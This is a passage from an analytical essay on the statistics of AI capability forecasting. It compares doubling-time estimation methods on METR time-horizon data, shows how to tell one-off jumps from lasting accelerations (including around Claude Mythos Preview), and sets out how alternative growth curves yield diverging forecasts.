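Adding one model from the middle of the long gap makes the methods disagree. With GPT-4o included at 5 minutes, the jump-only doubling time stays at 151 days and the step-function one falls slightly, to 149. Least squares drops to 137 days and the interpolated fit to 130. Without a data point from 2024, the results of those two methods had in effect depended on steady growth through the year. The new least-squares figure is closer to the 131 days that METR found with its full set of models since 2023.

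For the full window, the two slopes are practically the same, but the jump-only standard error is about four times the least-squares one. Least squares treats each deviation from the trend as a separate error that averages out, while the random walk behind the jump-only error treats it as a permanent shift in level. The 95% interval for the doubling time runs from 81 days to more than three years for the jump-only estimate, compared with 124 to 193 days for least squares. Without GPT-4, the jump-only interval includes zero growth.

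More than 90% of the estimated shock variance comes from o3, which doubled the record after 51 days, when average growth would have produced a third of a doubling. If part of that jump was measurement error, the random walk overstates how much real progress varies. If shocks do persist, the least-squares error is too small. The true uncertainty probably lies between the two estimates, but five AI models are too few to determine where.

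The gap between the two methods matters most for forecasts. Both predict about 2.4 further doublings in the year after Claude Opus 4.5, but the typical forecast error is about 0.5 doublings (a factor of 1.4 in the horizon) under the fixed trend and 1.3 doublings (a factor of 2.4) under the random walk.

A random walk this noisy is not unusual for a technology that improves quickly. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies tend to have larger shocks. DNA sequencing improved fastest in their data. Its cost halved about every ten months, with yearly shocks of about 1.2 halvings. Capability across the five AI models doubles about every five months, with estimated yearly shocks of about 1.1 doublings.

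One clear fault of the random walk is that it allows the frontier to fall, which a series of records can't do. With normally distributed shocks of this size, the frontier would have about a one in nine chance of being lower after 109 days than before. The model is useful as a warning about uncertainty, but it doesn't literally describe how records arrive.

### Why daily values look so precise

The two daily methods have the smallest standard errors in the table, but they use no additional measurements. The regression receives one value for each of the 987 days from GPT-4's release to Claude Opus 4.5's, and 713 of these values are copies of GPT-4's horizon.

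The usual formula for the standard error counts every day as new evidence because it assumes that each value has its own independent error. But when a value is repeated, its error is repeated too. If METR's estimate for GPT-4 is too low, it is too low on all 713 days, and averaging over them doesn't reduce the error.

The standard error depends on how often the staircase is sampled. Recording it every hour instead of every day gives 24 times as many values and an almost identical slope, but the standard error falls by a factor of √24, or nearly five. Recording it every minute shrinks the standard error further, so an analyst could make it as small as they liked without measuring another AI model.

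The step-function fit is poor. Its typical miss is about 1.5 doublings, a factor of nearly three in the horizon, because a rising line can't match GPT-4's long flat stretch. The formula still gives a 95% interval of 145 to 160 days for the doubling time.

Interpolation makes the problem worse because it replaces the flat stretches with invented values that lie on straight lines. These values fall close to the fitted line, so they also shrink the residuals. The resulting interval for the doubling time is 148 to 150 days, but adding GPT-4o moved the estimate to 130 days, about 18 days below that interval.

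Epoch AI partly accounts for this repetition in its comparison of growth curves, which it ran on both daily forms and on the records alone. To check its rankings, it drops contiguous blocks of 10% of the daily values instead of single days. Dropping one day from a staircase would change almost nothing, because the days on either side usually have the same value. But in the five-model example, a 10% block is about 99 days long and GPT-4's flat stretch lasts 713, so no block could remove GPT-4 from the data. On the Epoch index, GPT-4 held the lead for 352 days, which is also longer than a 10% block in any window shorter than about nine and a half years.

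A safer approach is to remove or resample whole AI models and rebuild the daily series each time. The slope can still come from daily values, but the uncertainty reflects the number of measured models.

### A few large ideas or many small ones

Even with perfect measurements, jumps that arrive at random would leave the growth rate uncertain. The amount of uncertainty depends on whether progress comes in a few large pieces or many small ones. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) works this out for a model of AI research in which progress speeds up further progress.

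In their model, each new idea multiplies AI capability by a fixed factor, and ideas arrive at random moments. Greater capability makes the next idea arrive sooner on average. Without the randomness, growth accelerates until capability becomes infinite at a definite date, called a singularity. With a starting pace of one doubling per 4.5 months, this happens after 16.65 months. No real quantity becomes infinite, and Li and colleagues stress that their dates are illustrations, not forecasts. The date is useful for showing how much the timing varies.

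They kept the starting pace the same and changed only the size of the ideas:

| Each idea multiplies capability by | Mean time to the singularity, months | 5%–95% range, months | Chance within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 16.7 | 15.5–17.9 | practically zero |
| 1.1 | 17.0 | 13.4–21.0 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 19.0 | 9.7–31.9 | 14% |
| 10 | 25.2 | 6.9–57.0 | 20% |

If each idea improves capability by 1%, the date is almost fixed. If each idea improves it tenfold, the date could come within seven months or take nearly five years, even though the starting pace is the same. The date varies more with large ideas because it depends on a few long waits between ideas, which don't average out as many short waits do. Large ideas therefore raise the chance of both a very early and a very late date.

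The effect doesn't depend on the feedback. Suppose jumps of equal size arrive at random at a constant average rate, so the number in a given period follows a Poisson distribution. If the expected number is N, its standard deviation is √N, and the standard deviation of total growth is 1/√N of its mean. At one doubling per 4.5 months, growth over two years averages 5.3 doublings. The standard deviation is 0.3 doublings if each jump adds 1%, 2.3 if each jump is a doubling, and 4.2 if each is tenfold.

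METR's January data contain 11 record-setting models and therefore ten jumps, so by this method the timing of the jumps alone would make the growth rate uncertain by about 32%. That is probably too high, because a new AI model usually combines many separate improvements and companies plan their releases. Li and colleagues point out that if several random waits are grouped into one idea, the wait for the group no longer follows the distribution their model uses. The wait for several improvements together also varies less, relative to its length, than the wait for one. Li and colleagues list the size of an idea as a parameter with no direct counterpart in data, so nobody can read it off a chart of releases.

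Large jumps also make "doubling time" ambiguous. Li and colleagues distinguish three meanings, based on the expected growth of capability, the expected growth of its logarithm, or the expected time until capability first reaches twice its starting level. The three agree when growth is smoothly exponential, but not when it comes in jumps. If each new idea multiplies capability by ten and the average pace on the log scale is 4.5 months per doubling, the first doubling takes 14.95 months on average, because capability stays flat until the first idea arrives. The jump-only growth rate uses the second meaning. It describes an average over many jumps, so it is a poor guide to how long the next doubling will take.

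The same paper shows how little a few jumps reveal about changes of pace. An observer who sees every idea arrive, and who knows the starting rate and exactly how strong any speed-up would be, has to decide whether ideas are coming at a constant rate or speeding up as in the model. Keeping both kinds of error below 5% takes 130 ideas of 1% each, which arrive in 6.6 months on average if growth is accelerating. Nine ideas are enough if each is a doubling, but they take 17.3 months to arrive, leaving less than 9% of the expected time to the singularity.

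As ideas get smaller, the number required grows less than proportionally. If each idea raises the log of the arrival rate by ℓ, the evidence after n ideas is roughly proportional to ℓ²n³, so the number needed is proportional to ℓ^(−2/3). In practice, analysts have much less evidence, because they see occasional releases instead of every idea and have to estimate the old pace from the same few points.

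### Matching the method to the question

Jump-only growth is the natural measure for a historical question, such as how quickly the best available AI improved between two particular releases. The random-walk error doesn't apply there, because the calculation only describes past change. The only uncertainty is in the two measured horizons and in whether the suite represents the tasks of interest. The wide random-walk error matters when someone uses the result to estimate a lasting growth rate.

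The step function suits questions about exposure. A regulator who wants to know what the public could use on an average day in 2024 should count every day of the long period when GPT-4 was at the frontier. The step function is more useful here than the slope of a line fitted to it, because the line gives the newest record hardly any weight.

Least squares on the record-setting models is a better default for estimating the pace of the underlying technology. It weights each model equally and doesn't add made-up values for the days between releases. Interpolation makes sense when releases bunch together and the analyst has reason to think that progress inside the companies was smoother than their releases. It is risky across a gap as long as the one after GPT-4.

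Experience with other technologies favours starting short-range forecasts from the latest record instead of the fitted line. In the five-model example, this makes little difference to the central forecast, because Claude Opus 4.5 lies only 0.08 doublings above the line. It would have mattered in February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was half a doubling below the line. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and assuming one doubling every 151 days would have given a forecast of about 76 minutes for o3, which METR measured at 121 minutes. The line gives 109 minutes for the same date, but with the benefit of hindsight, because the fit includes o3 and later models.

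## Telling a one-off jump from a lasting acceleration

When a new AI model scores far above the trend, progress may have sped up for good, the frontier may have jumped once and gone back to its old pace, or the score may just be lucky. Whether it was a lasting acceleration or a one-off jump hardly affects a forecast for next month, but it can change a forecast for two years ahead by a large factor.

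### Three hypotheses

Suppose the log₂ horizon followed the line y = a + bt up to a breakpoint at date T₀. After that date, it could take one of three forms:

Level shift: y = a + bt + c

Change of slope: y = a + bt + d(t − T₀)

Both: y = a + bt + c + d(t − T₀)

Here c is the size of the jump in doublings, and d is the number of extra doublings a year. A jump alone leaves the doubling time at 1/b, but a change in slope makes it 1/(b + d).

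The first model after the breakpoint can't separate these hypotheses, because many combinations of c and d match its distance above the old line exactly. For example, the old pace might be two doublings a year, and a new model might come out two months after T₀, one doubling above the line. A jump of one doubling would explain this and leave the doubling time at six months. Six extra doublings a year would explain it equally well and cut the doubling time to 1.5 months. So would a jump of half a doubling plus three extra doublings a year, for a doubling time of 2.4 months.

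The predictions separate only for later models. The table gives the distance above the old line in doublings.

| Months after the breakpoint | Level shift | Change of slope | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 12 | 1 | 6 | 3.5 |

This example is extreme, and a realistic change of slope takes longer to detect. Suppose the pace rises from two doublings a year to four, and a new record arrives every two months. Suppose also that the analyst knows the old trend line exactly, and that each model deviates from the trend by an independent error of about 0.35 doublings, as in the five-model example. If the analyst allows for a jump of unknown size, the change in slope is 1.3 standard errors after three models, 2.1 after four and 3.0 after five. Reliable detection therefore takes about five models, spanning eight months. With errors of 0.7 doublings,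 it takes eight models, spanning 14 months.

### Why searching for a breakpoint needs a stricter test

An analyst who fixes the breakpoint before looking at the data can use an ordinary significance test. If the slope never changed, the test gives a false positive 5% of the time.

Trying every possible date for a change in trend and keeping the one with the best fit makes a false alarm more likely, because the search will find any stretch where random errors happen to bend the points. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5%. A crude remedy is to test each of the ten dates at the 0.5% level. A better one is to simulate many straight-line series with the same amount of noise, run the same search on each, and see how often it improves the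 fit by at least as much as it did on the real data.

An analyst who tests for a break because the newest model looks impressive has the same problem, even without running a search, since they chose the date after seeing the data.

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) deals with a related difficulty, which is that extra parameters always improve a fit. For least squares it is

BIC = n ln(S/n) + k ln(n)

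where n is the number of data points, S is the sum of squared misses and k is the number of fitted parameters. The analyst prefers the fit with the lower BIC, so each extra parameter has to earn its place by reducing S. With 12 models, a change of slope at a date fixed beforehand must reduce S by at least 19%. If the analyst also estimates the date, that adds a second parameter and the requirement rises to 34%. Allowing a jump as well raises it to 46%.

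These hurdles are low for so few models. If the straight line were already correct, adding two ordinary parameters would clear the 34% hurdle by chance about one time in five. A chance success is more likely with a breakpoint, because its date is found by searching and has no meaning if the slope never changes. With a dozen models, a better BIC for the line with a break is therefore a reason to take the break seriously, but weak proof of it.

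The penalty has almost no effect when the fit uses daily values, which mostly repeat earlier ones. With the 987 days in the five-model example, a fit with an estimated breakpoint could be preferred even if it reduced S by only 1.4%.

### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

Testing fits on data they have not yet used is a more direct check, and Epoch AI did this in its April 2026 study. It covered four metrics:

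- the ECI, with an added score for GPT-3.5 that takes the series back to March 2022
- the log of METR's 50% time horizon
- a mathematics index, built from question-level results on school competition problems and much harder research-level ones
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which AI models write machine-learning code for unusual tasks

Epoch AI prepared each dataset in four ways. One kept only record-setting models, and another kept the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two were the daily staircase and the daily interpolated series.

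It then fitted eight curves to each version. The simplest was a single straight line. A piecewise fit used BIC to choose between that line and one with a breakpoint. The "reasoning split" fitted one straight line to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and another to all other models. The remaining five curves (log-augmented linear, quadratic, power-law, exponential and hyperbolic) accelerate smoothly.

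Epoch AI tested each curve by fitting it to the early data, predicting everything that came later, then adding one observation and repeating. The first training period ended in January 2024 for METR's horizons, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML, so that every curve had at least four or five points to start from. Epoch AI measured the typical error for the next point and for periods of 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It chose six months as the primary forecast period in advance, so it could not pick whichever period gave the neatest answer.

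Fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions on the ECI, METR's time horizons and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models, so the best fit had both a jump and a change of slope. The main conclusions held across all four ways of preparing the data.

On WeirdML, a single straight line did best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because WeirdML allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that developers have not focused on in recent training. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration could have gone unnoticed.

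This is good evidence that the change was more than a one-off jump, since a steeper line kept making better predictions as new models arrived. It is weaker evidence about the form of the change. Epoch AI repeated the comparison with some observations dropped, and counted a curve among the best performers if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of trials. Several smoothly accelerating curves also did well, and Epoch AI concludes that it can't determine a precise growth rate. None of the eight curves was a pure level shift, with two parallel lines, so the study didn't directly test a one-off jump against the reasoning split.

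Fitting a separate trend to reasoning models also benefits from hindsight. By April 2026 everyone knew that these models had succeeded, but a forecaster in June 2024 would have had no reason to give them their own line. The three metrics that show acceleration are also not independent, because the ECI includes mathematics benchmarks. All three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and developers can easily train for them. Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

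Within the same few months, developers began to use more computing power for each answer and more reinforcement learning (training by reward for correct results). The effects of these two changes can't be separated using the data, so the label "reasoning" shouldn't be treated as a full explanation.

### The ECI's breakpoint in April 2024

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the earlier work behind the ECI, used a dated break instead of a split by type. It combined 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. A single line through the record-setting models rises by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). With a breakpoint in April 2024, growth nearly doubles, from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year.

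Ho and colleagues also matched their scale to METR's horizons. In their formula, an extra unit of capability multiplies the horizon by e^3.69, or about 40. The slower slope then corresponds to a doubling time of 6.4 months and the faster one to 3.3 months. The single line gives about 4.1 months, a pace that describes neither period. (The paper's main text puts it at around five months, but a footnote works it out as four.)

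The April 2024 bend is compatible with a jump and a change of slope in September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, so the earlier date doesn't rule them out as the cause. If the two lines of a piecewise fit have to meet, the fit can't include a jump, and the bend appears too early. When a jump of c and an extra slope of d arrive together, the later line meets the earlier one c/d years before the true date. With Ho and colleagues' slopes, d is 0.337 units a year, so a jump of only 0.14 units in September would move the bend back about five months, to April. The record in their data rose by 0.35, from 1.81 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June to 2.16 for o1-mini in September.

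Ho and colleagues also tested their method on synthetic data and found that it can detect rapid accelerations. This check is useful because a method that smoothed over a known acceleration would be no good for finding an unknown one. However, whoever makes synthetic data chooses when the acceleration happens and how noisy the scores are, both of which are unknown in real data.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the slope ratio

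Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to selected partners. In the system card (the technical report that accompanies a model), Anthropic introduced its own version of the ECI, the AECI. The AECI draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores cannot be compared with Epoch AI's.

To look for an acceleration, Anthropic took only its own models that advanced its frontier and fitted two lines, one before a breakpoint and one after it. It tried the breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview, and the slope ratio (the later slope divided by the earlier one) ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. Growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year when the breakpoint is at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 when it is one model later, at Claude Opus 4.6.

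The earlier slopes are almost identical, so the disagreement comes entirely from the later ones. If Mythos Preview lies E points above an old line with slope b, and the break comes s years before it, a later line that starts on the old one and runs through Mythos Preview gives

slope ratio = 1 + E/(bs)

Anthropic later put Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above the old trend line, which rises 13.6 points a year. The acceleration this implies depends heavily on when the trend is assumed to have changed. If it changed at Opus 4.6, two months earlier, the new slope is 3.6 times the old one. If it changed at Opus 4.5, about four and a half months earlier, the ratio is 2.2, and if it changed a full year earlier, the ratio is 1.4. These ratios differ a little from Anthropic's because its scores changed between reports and its fits adjust both lines.

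With the break at Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview is the only model on the later line. Its leverage is exactly 1, so any error in its score directly changes the ratio. An error of up to four points either way could put the simplified ratio anywhere from 1.8 to 5.3. Errors of this size are realistic. Anthropic notes that few of its benchmarks are hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely, and that a different reasonable choice of benchmarks could raise or lower its score.

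Anthropic took some precautions against seeing a break in every new model. It removed groups of benchmarks and models in turn, and recalculated the index at each past release date using only the data available then. A bend remained, though its size varied a lot with the method. Anthropic concluded that its trajectory had bent upward, but did not claim to know whether the new slope would last.

### What the later models showed

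The first check came nine days later, when Claude Opus 4.7 scored about one point above the old line, well within the error. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Zvi took this as support for the view that Mythos Preview owed its lead to its larger size. Anthropic's slope ratio counts only models that set a new record, so it excluded Opus 4.7, which did not beat Mythos Preview. This rule is sensible for describing the frontier, but it means a model that falls short of the record can't lower the ratio.

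Opus 4.7 is of little use for estimating the future slope, because nine days is far too short to separate the hypotheses. It is more useful for identifying the cause. If Anthropic's general methods improved, its smaller models should eventually improve too, whereas an advantage from size would stay with the larger ones.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considers several explanations for the jump, which lead to different forecasts. Mythos Preview could be a fluke, or Anthropic could have been behind and caught up. Neither would cause a lasting change. Anthropic could also have trained the model with an unusually large amount of computing power, as its roughly fivefold price suggests, which would bring future progress forward but not sustain the faster pace. The pace would change lastingly if AI models are learning general skills that carry over to ever longer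 tasks, or if they are speeding up Anthropic's own research. Todd finds the fluke and the extra computing power most plausible.

Anthropic also doubts that AI assistance caused the bend. Based on interviews with the people involved, it attributes the gains it can identify to human research, but says it can't publish the details. In an informal survey, its staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic calculates that this would speed up overall progress by less than a factor of two, because research also depends on computing power. Mythos Preview also could not have helped much with its own development.

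Later system cards give a better test of the slope. In the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 was on the old trend but Opus 5 was above it, level with Claude Mythos 5. The card for Claude Mythos 5.1, from 1 September, adds one more score. The table compares the three highest scores with the old line extended at 13.6 points a year. The extended line starts at about 152.5, the score for Opus 4.6 as read off Anthropic's chart in *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis published about a month after the announcement.

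| AI model | Release in 2026 | AECI score | 95% interval | Old line, approximate | Lead, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | June | 161.3 | 157.3–165.4 | 157.1 | 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 162.1 | 158.0–167.3 | 158.8 | 3.3 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September | 162.0 | 158.2–169.0 | 160.2 | 1.7 |

If the slope of 67.4 points a year had lasted, Anthropic's frontier would have reached about 188 by September. At 28.8 points a year it would have reached about 172, and after a pure level shift about 166. Only the last figure falls within the interval for Mythos 5.1, and it is above the central estimate. On these numbers, the lead over the old line was shrinking, as it would if Mythos Preview had delivered some progress early.

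That reading is tentative because Anthropic recalculates every score for each card, the intervals are wider than the changes in the lead, and a shortage of hard benchmarks could hide real differences between the top models. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as above the historical line and roughly on the trend since Mythos Preview, with no sign of further acceleration.

METR's November study is more favourable to a lasting change, with a ratio of 1.9 for the period since October 2025. But a jump in the middle of a period also steepens the line fitted to that period. If the models were evenly spread, the weighting formula given earlier implies that a single jump of 5.8 points in April 2026 would by itself produce a ratio of about 1.6, which is inside METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The ratio shows that Anthropic's average pace rose over those 13 months, but not that the rise came from a steadily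 higher slope.

### Measuring a jump in years of earlier progress

Points and doublings make it hard to compare jumps on different metrics. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, measures a jump by how much earlier it arrived than the past trend predicted:

discontinuity = (new value − last value) / past rate − time elapsed

In an example from AI Impacts, a metric that had been growing by two units a year rises from 600 to 800 in five years. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 100 years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of more than ten years substantial and one of more than a hundred years large.

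Whether a data point counts as a jump depends on the trend the analyst assumes, as the history of ship sizes shows. Between 1637 and 1876, the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest class of warship jumped more than ten years ahead of a linear or exponential trend 11 times, but never that far ahead of a hyperbolic trend, whose growth rate keeps rising. The *Great Eastern*, an enormous civilian steamship, was about 400 years ahead of the exponential trend but only 11 or 13 years ahead of the hyperbolic one, depending on the measure of size.

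The same thing happens with o3, which doubled Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60-minute record after 51 days.

| Assumed earlier trend | Discontinuity at o3, days |
|---|---|
| Constant minutes per day, GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 719 |
| Doubling every 207 days (METR, 2019–2025) | 158 |
| Doubling every 174 days (GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 125 |
| Doubling every 89 days (METR, since 2024) | 39 |

o3 was nearly two years or less than six weeks ahead of schedule, depending on the trend used for comparison. Assuming a faster trend makes the jump look smaller, so an estimate of "months ahead" can't show whether the trend itself has changed. Mythos Preview's 5.8-point jump is about five months of progress at 13.6 points a year, but it shrinks to zero when measured against a steeper line drawn through the model itself.

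AI Impacts' cases also show that a jump and a lasting acceleration can occur together. A superconductor discovered in 1987 was 140 years ahead of trend, and the record temperature for superconductivity then rose 5.7 kelvin a year, up from 0.41. Shortly after the printing press arrived, the doubling time of European book production fell from 104 years to 43. These cases don't show how common the combination is, because AI Impacts looked for trends likely to contain jumps.

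### How far ahead Mythos Preview was

Estimates for Mythos Preview range from less than one month ahead of trend to more than seven, partly because analysts compared it with different trends. *How good is Mythos?* puts the model five to seven months ahead on Anthropic's index, whose trend line includes only Anthropic's models. The paper then estimates the model's score on Epoch AI's index, whose trend includes every developer, and finds a lead of about one month, with a range from one month behind to 3.7 months ahead. A company that is catching up with its rivals can jump well ahead of its own trend but only slightly ahead of the industry's.

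The estimated lead also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Replacing SWE-bench Verified, a flawed coding benchmark, with the more reliable SWE-bench Pro and adding a few others raises it to two months. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index has more coding and long multi-step tasks, on which Mythos Preview was especially strong.

Even the release date is debatable, because the analysis dates Mythos Preview from its announcement but dates other AI models from when the public could use them. If Mythos Preview should be dated a month later, a one-month lead disappears.

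The widest disagreement is about cybersecurity. *How good is Mythos?* pools several cyber benchmarks and finds a median lead of 0.75 months, with a 90th percentile of 2.6 months. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) finds a lead of about seven months, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

Most of the gap has identifiable causes. Some of the first outside tests of Mythos Preview used an early version from inside Anthropic. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published higher results after testing the much stronger version that partners received in April. Epoch AI could also use two newer benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which test whether AI models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. These were hard enough to show a large difference between Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while models already scored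 so close to the maximum on several older benchmarks that any lead would have been nearly invisible.

The two analyses disagree about CyberGym, on which Mythos Preview scored 83% and GPT-5.5 scored 82%. *How good is Mythos?* treats it as a benchmark with room to improve and as the strongest evidence against a large jump. Epoch AI suspects that scores are essentially at their ceiling, because the benchmark's instructions don't make clear that a model must use one particular flaw. Anthropic found that frontier models cause a crash more than 95% of the time when any flaw counts.

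The estimates also differ because they combine benchmarks in different ways. *How good is Mythos?* fits a trend to each benchmark and takes the median lead, so a few very large leads hardly affect the result. If six benchmarks gave leads of 0, 0, 1, 1, 8 and 10 months, the median would be one month and the average more than three. Epoch AI instead places all its benchmarks on a common scale, where much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from a few difficult tests.

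Epoch AI's estimate is the better guide to the ability to develop working attacks, since it uses later evidence on the version that partners received. The lower estimate was reasonable for the data available in May. Neither applies to finding unknown flaws in source code, for which Epoch AI found no public benchmark with room for higher scores. In May 2026, serious flaws reported by 21 organisations were 262% above their 2025 level. This looks like another jump, but it may partly reflect greater spending on searches. Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for the search.

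## Superexponential and saturating curves

A single doubling time describes growth only if the growth is exponential. On any other curve the doubling time changes from day to day, and a published figure is an average over the window. With y for the log₂ of the horizon, the doubling time at date t is the inverse of the slope at that date:

T(t) = 1 / (dy/dt)

Growth is superexponential if T shrinks over time and subexponential if it lengthens. On a saturating curve, which levels off, T lengthens without limit.

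### The alternatives on a log scale

All five curves in the table have a doubling time of six months today. The last two columns give the doubling time, in months, one and two years from now.

| Curve | y, the log₂ horizon | Doubling time at date t | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | a + bt | 1/b | 6 | 6 |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | 1/(b + 2ct) | 4 | 3 |
| Power law | a + bt^k | 1/(kbt^(k−1)) | 4.9 | 4.2 |
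| Hyperbolic | a − q log₂(t₁ − t) | (t₁ − t) ln 2 / q | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Logistic | log₂K − log₂(1 + e^(−r(t−t₀))) | ln 2 / (r(1 − h/K)) | 8.2 | 18.5 |

The quadratic here has c = 0.5, so its growth rate rises by one doubling per year each year. The power law has an exponent k of 1.5 and a starting date two years ago. It is superexponential when k is above 1 and subexponential when k is below 1.

The hyperbola reaches infinity at a date t₁, in this case 26 months away with q = 3. With q = 1, the horizon doubles each time the time left until t₁ halves, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

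The logistic curve here describes the horizon over time, unlike the one METR fits to a single AI model's results. It has a ceiling K, and today's horizon h is 10% of K. Growth in minutes per day is fastest at the inflection point, on date t₀, when the horizon is half of K. The doubling time is then twice its early value, and the horizon will not double again.

### Why short stretches look straight

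Over a short enough window, any smooth curve is a straight line plus a slight bend whose size grows with the square of the window's length. A hyperbola looks straight when t₁ is far away, as does a logistic curve when the horizon is far below its ceiling. While the horizon is below 10% of the ceiling, the logistic doubling time is at most 11% longer than it was at the start.

The quadratic in the table shows how hard curvature can be to detect. Its pace rises from two doublings a year to four over two years. Suppose 12 AI models come out at equal intervals over those two years and lie exactly on the curve. A straight line fitted to them misses by about 0.17 doublings on average, half the scatter of 0.35 doublings in the five-model example. With 0.35 doublings of scatter added, the estimated curvature would typically be only about 1.7 standard errors from zero, too little to establish that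 the pace had changed.

Two years after the window ends, though, the quadratic is 4.3 doublings above the extended line, so its horizon is about 20 times as long.

### Moss's reanalysis

The same thing happens with METR's real data. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four curves to the results from METR's January task suite and found that they match past results about equally well but give different forecasts.

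Moss merged METR's two stages into one, using a Bayesian version of item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and questions' difficulty together. Here the AI models are the students and the tasks are the questions. Difficulty rises on average with the log of the time humans take, but two tasks of the same length can differ. Ability follows one of four curves over time: linear (meaning exponential growth in the horizon), quadratic, power-law or saturating. The saturating curve puts the ceiling on ability, so the log of the horizon follows an S-curve, unlike in the logistic curve in the table above.

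The linear curve gives a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1. Moss compared the four curves by how well they predict individual results left out of the fit, and their scores differed by at most about six points. These are the dates at which three of them reach a 50% horizon of one month and one of 125 years, the level Moss uses as an example of what automating coding might require:

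| Curve | One month, mean date | 95% interval | 125 years, mean date | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | March 2028 – May 2029 | July 2032 | June 2031 – October 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 – October 2028 | December 2029 | July 2028 – March 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 – January 2029 | June 2030 | December 2028 – January 2033 |

The saturating curve almost never reaches a horizon of one month or 125 years. The mean dates from the other three curves span ten months for the one-month horizon and more than two and a half years for the 125-year horizon. Going from one month to 125 years takes about 10.6 doublings. These average 4.4 months each on the linear curve, close to its fitted pace, but 2.4 months on the quadratic and 2.7 on the power law. Quoting a doubling time of 4.3 months for the late 2020s therefore assumes the linear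 curve.

Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The estimated date hardly moved from Moss's starting assumption, so the data held practically no information about it. The data were more informative about whether growth was slowing, since the power-law fit did not support subexponential growth.

A member of METR's staff replied that METR has data going back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that some of the four curves probably wouldn't fit the earlier years. He expected the straight line and a power law that bends slightly upwards to fit the whole period best. Moss then refitted all four curves to the old and new results combined, and the scores were even closer, within about three points of each other. Growth in the longer series is also visibly slower before Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and no single smooth curve follows this kink well.

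The refit only partly addresses the objection. Four curves that all miss the kink can still score similarly, and Moss did not fit two straight lines with a breakpoint between them. The scores also measure how well a curve predicts a missing result from the same period, which is easier than predicting the results of future AI models. Epoch AI, however, withheld later models when it tested eight curves, and several smoothly accelerating curves still performed well.

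Moss warns that all the intervals are too narrow because the analysis treats every human time as exactly known. This affects 80% horizons the most. For Claude Opus 4.5, Moss estimates an 80% horizon of about 110 minutes for tasks of average difficulty for their length, but only about 5 minutes for tasks picked at random. The second figure is lower because unusually hard tasks lower the success rate by more than easy ones raise it. METR's figure is 42 minutes. A statistician who works with METR built a similar Bayesian model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AI models. He suggests that Moss's 5-minute figure is so low because some human times are only rough estimates, and the analysis counts errors in those estimates as real differences in difficulty.

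For the linear curve, changing the definition moves the date of a one-month 80% horizon from February 2029 to October 2030. This 20-month shift is larger than the effect of the choice of curve on the 50% date, even though the definition barely affects the doubling time.

### Whether a horizon can become infinite

Some forecasters expect superexponential growth because of how the time horizon is defined. Kwa and colleagues point out that an AI able to do everything human experts can, with a success rate of at least 50%, would have an infinite 50% horizon. An exponential never reaches infinity, so if developers ever build such a system, the horizon must at some point have grown faster than exponentially.

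The assumption that expert-level AI would succeed half the time at tasks of any length is weak, because people may not do so either. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a post from early 2026, calculates that the people METR timed had a 50% horizon of 98 minutes, compared with 137 minutes for GPT-5. Extending the human success curve to month-long tasks gives a success rate of about 3%. METR gives these human success rates little weight, because participants had weak incentives to finish long tasks. But if METR's longer tasks are also harder in other ways, an AI could outperform every expert and still have a finite 50% horizon.

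The post instead proposes measuring the task length up to which an AI model succeeds more often than people do. Suppose the log-odds of success are α + β log₂ t for a task of human length t, with separate values of α and β for the AI model and for people. The two lines cross where

log₂ t = (α_AI − α_human) / (β_human − β_AI)

GPT-5 was more reliable than METR's participants on tasks of up to about 4.5 hours. The task length up to which models outperform the participants has a doubling time of 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the ordinary 50% horizon over the same period. This length can become infinite even if a model isn't perfectly reliable, because the model's and participants' reliability curves only need to have the same slope.

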